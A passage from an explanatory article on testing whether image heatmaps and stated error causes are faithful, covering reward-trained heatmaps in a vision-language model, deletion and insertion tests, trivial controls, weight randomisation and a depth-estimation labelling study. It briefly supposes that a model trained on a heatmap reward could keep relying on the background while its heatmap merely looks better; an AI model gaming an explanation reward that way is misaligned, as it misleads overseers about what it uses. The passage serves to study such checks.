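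3. Each answer receives a reward, which is this share plus one point for a correct answer and one point for the right format.
4. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

The share inside the box resembles precision in the pixel matrix. A heatmap with all its importance on a single point in the box would get the full reward, which is the same loophole that mosaic scores have. The results for the model with 7 billion parameters were:

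| Training | Importance inside the box | Hottest point inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Rewards for correctness and format only | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| All three rewards | 30.1% | 38.6% |

More than half of the improvement came without any reward for the heatmap.

Twelve volunteers then rated the heatmaps for ten examples on a scale of one to five, based on whether they were coherent and fitted the question, the reasoning and the answer. The average rating rose from 3.6 for the original model to 4.5 for the trained one. This small study suggests that the training made the heatmaps more convincing. It can't show that the heatmaps became more faithful, because the volunteers couldn't see what the model used.

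As with Gao and colleagues' network, training may have improved the heatmaps without changing what the model uses. The heatmap method counts only each image region's direct effect on the words of the answer, or on the reasoning that leads to it, and leaves out effects that pass through other parts of the network. Gong and colleagues cite earlier findings that these indirect effects are small, but they might not stay small once training rewards a model for its direct effects. The model could keep using the background indirectly while its heatmap looks better.

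Some results suggest a real change. The average score on nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher than after the same training without the heatmap reward. Gong and colleagues also report that adding noise to the evidence reduced the trained model's accuracy more than the original's, while adding noise to the background reduced it less. This is better evidence than the ratings because it tests the model's answers.

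But their main tests of the heatmap method's faithfulness used an untrained model with 3 billion parameters, so those tests can't show whether the method stayed faithful after training. A developer should repeat them on the trained model and use a second heatmap method that played no part in the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding agreement made a reasonable-looking heatmap a weaker sign of a correct prediction.

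### A procedure for testing faithfulness

A developer can add these checks to any score based on human judgement:

1. State which question the heatmap should answer. Decide in advance how much of the image to remove and what to put in its place.
2. Remove the highlighted regions, starting with the most important, and record how far the model's score falls. This is the deletion test.
3. Start from a blank or blurred image, add the same regions back in the same order, and record how far the score rises. This is the insertion test.
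4. Repeat both tests with trivial controls that cover the same area.
5. Replace the model's weights with random numbers and check whether the heatmap changes.
6. Repeat the deletion and insertion tests with another way of filling the gaps.

### Deletion and insertion

Samek and colleagues extended an earlier deletion test to colour images and used it to compare three heatmap methods on three large datasets. LRP, which several of them had helped develop, came out ahead of gradients and deconvolution. One common summary is the average fall in the score over *K* steps:

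$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(x)-f(x_k)\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the score for the original image and *f*(*x<sub>k</sub>*) is the score after *k* removals. If the score starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, the drops from the original score are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, which average 0.60.

The deletion and insertion tests can disagree. Suppose a photograph has the same watermark in two corners and either one is enough for the model to classify it as a horse. A heatmap that highlights only one watermark will fail the deletion test, because the other is still there, but pass the insertion test, because the highlighted one raises the score by itself. When evidence works only in combination, removing any one part lowers the score, but the heatmap does badly on insertion until all the parts are visible.

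Gong and colleagues' tests of the 3-billion-parameter model include a clear disagreement. They measured how likely the model's original answer remained, on a scale where 0 is the result for a blank image and 100 is the result for the full image. After removing or adding 15% of the pixels in photographs from COCO, a large image collection, they found:

| Heatmap method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
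|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues' method | 59.5 | 14.4 |
| LRP adapted to attention | 64.2 | 12.1 |
| Attention rollout | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| Token activation map | 79.3 | 23.5 |

The token activation map ranked first of seven methods on insertion but fifth on deletion.

Both tests create the kind of unusual images that mosaics were designed to avoid. On another dataset, showing only the top 5% of pixels gave all seven methods a score below zero, meaning that the original answer was less likely than with a blank image.

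The filling used to replace deleted pixels can also matter. Elisha and colleagues found similar trends with black pixels, blur and noise, but Kuturin and colleagues found that a different filling could turn an advantage into a disadvantage. A heatmap also scores better on a deletion test if it highlights suppressors. This is reasonable if the test is meant to show what the model used, but not if users will take the highlighted pixels as evidence for the class.

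### Trivial controls

A large fall in the score isn't enough to show that a heatmap is informative. Suppose a model gives "dog" a score of 0.90, and a developer removes a tenth of the photograph in three different ways:

| What the developer removes | Score afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmap's highlighted tenth | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| A centred blob | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Random patches | 0.80 | 0.10 |

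The heatmap adds only 0.05 over the centred blob, which scores well because most photographers put the subject near the middle. A comparison with random patches doesn't account for this, so the heatmap seems to add 0.40.

One image can't show whether an advantage of 0.05 is more than chance. The developer should subtract the control's score from the heatmap's for each image and then average the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% confidence interval for an average of 0.05 runs from about 0.01 to 0.09 with 100 images. With 25 images it runs from about −0.03 to 0.13, so the heatmap may have no advantage.

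Kuturin and colleagues used such controls to test heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews. The study also shows why a high test score is not enough. An early detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on new photographs, but the score fell to 0.7254 when the researchers saved the generated images in the same file format as the real ones. The detector had mostly learned to recognise the format. The researchers discovered this by changing the files, not by inspecting heatmaps.

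They tested 15 heatmap methods on an improved detector, along with a random map, a centred blob and an edge map. The images were 200 real photographs with an AI-edited part and 60 fully generated ones. The first two columns of results give the average fall in the detector's score beyond the fall for the random map. The third measures how well each map picks out the edited region, where 1 is perfect:

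| Map | Deletion, edited photographs | Deletion, generated images | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 | +0.078 | 0.360 |
| Pool decomposition | +0.045 | +0.052 | 0.138 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.183 |
| Centred blob | +0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edge map | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 |
| Random map | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

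Twelve of the 15 methods clearly beat the random map on edited photographs, and the three that did not were all variants of Grad-CAM. Eight of the 15 clearly beat it on generated images. Neither the blob nor the edge map clearly beat the random map on either set.

The centred blob had almost the best overlap with the edit, although it contains no information about the detector. Occlusion had a much lower overlap but a far larger effect on the detector's score. Pool decomposition, which traces the score through the detector's final pooling step, overlapped less than the random map did and still passed the deletion test. Ranking these maps by overlap would therefore have favoured the wrong ones for explaining the detector.

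The overlap scores are also limited, because the reference region is only the part the editing tool was asked to change, and some tools left traces elsewhere.

The comparison also depends on which control the researchers choose. On edited photographs, the blob's average was higher than the random map's, so beating the random map was the easier test. Pool decomposition's advantage of 0.045 is barely more than the blob's 0.037. But a heatmap that fails to beat a centred blob isn't necessarily wrong, because the evidence may be in the middle. Testing on photographs with off-centre objects would help to distinguish a heatmap that finds evidence in the middle from one that favours the centre regardless of the evidence.

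The result can also depend on the model. An earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, gave a nearly constant score, and no heatmap method beat the random map. A deletion test reveals little about heatmaps if the model's output hardly changes. On that detector, filling the deleted areas with an average colour instead of blur also reversed the results for the methods that highlight whole regions. The researchers did not repeat this comparison on the improved detector, so its ranking of heatmap methods has been tested only with blur.

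They also had to exclude one standard method because it produced a blank map for every image with their software. Developers should check for blank maps before calculating averages.

### Randomising the weights

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so if replacing them with random numbers leaves a heatmap almost unchanged, the heatmap can't be showing what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation failed this test in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, while Grad-CAM's Focus score fell to the chance level when Arias-Duart and colleagues randomised a network. Re Depaolini and Hasson also mention that Grad-CAM passed earlier randomisation tests.

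Passing the test shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights. A program could use the weights to seed a random-number generator and colour the image with the results. This map would change completely with new weights but still explain nothing. Kuturin and colleagues' results suggest that this limitation matters in practice, since variants of Grad-CAM did no better than a random map on their detector. But that detector was a transformer, and Grad-CAM was made for convolutional networks.

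The result can also depend on how similarity is measured, so developers should compare how the heatmaps rank the pixels as well as how they look, as Adebayo and colleagues did. A more demanding test compares two working networks that have learned different things, as Clark and colleagues did with watermarks. A method's heatmaps can change a lot when a network's weights are randomized, yet barely differ between a network that relies on a watermark and one that doesn't.

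### Testing a stated cause

Similar checks work for explanations in words. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) studied models that estimate the distance to each point in a photograph. Their program found regions with large errors and named a likely cause, such as the edge of an object, a thin object, a reflection or a surface without texture.

Five people, three of whom co-wrote the study, looked at 300 of these regions without seeing the program's labels and chose a cause for each. The program's labels matched their consensus about as often as chance would predict (kappa 0.05). The raters also agreed only modestly with each other (alpha 0.32), so their consensus was an uncertain standard.

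The researchers also altered the images to see whether the errors changed. They paired each labelled region with a control region without that label but with a similar size, distance and starting error, and altered both in the same way. Enlarging the image reduced errors at the edges of objects more than in the control regions. The other three tests, which enlarged images with thin objects, brightened dark regions and added texture to plain surfaces, showed no reliable effect. The researchers call the one positive result exploratory because they had changed the controls after an earlier test showed no effect.

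Human judgement and the image tests supported different labels. When the program gave a lack of texture as the cause, the raters agreed 50% of the time, compared with 23% expected from how often they chose that cause, yet adding texture did not reliably help. When the program gave an edge as the cause, the raters agreed only 28% of the time, compared with 21% expected, but the image test supported this label.

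Even the edge label needed checking against a simpler measure. It matched the edges marked in the main dataset well, but so did the share of the region's pixels where the distance changes sharply. The rest of the program's edge rule added almost nothing to that measurement.

A negative result doesn't rule out a cause, because the alteration may not have removed it. For example, the added texture may have been the wrong kind. Ali and colleagues' results for reflections show how a cause can be real even when its label is unreliable. In computer-generated scenes, removing reflected highlights reduced errors more in regions that had more of them, so the highlights probably did cause errors. But the program had not given the reflection label to any region in those scenes. It had learned to assign that label based on missing depth-sensor readings, and computer-generated scenes have none.
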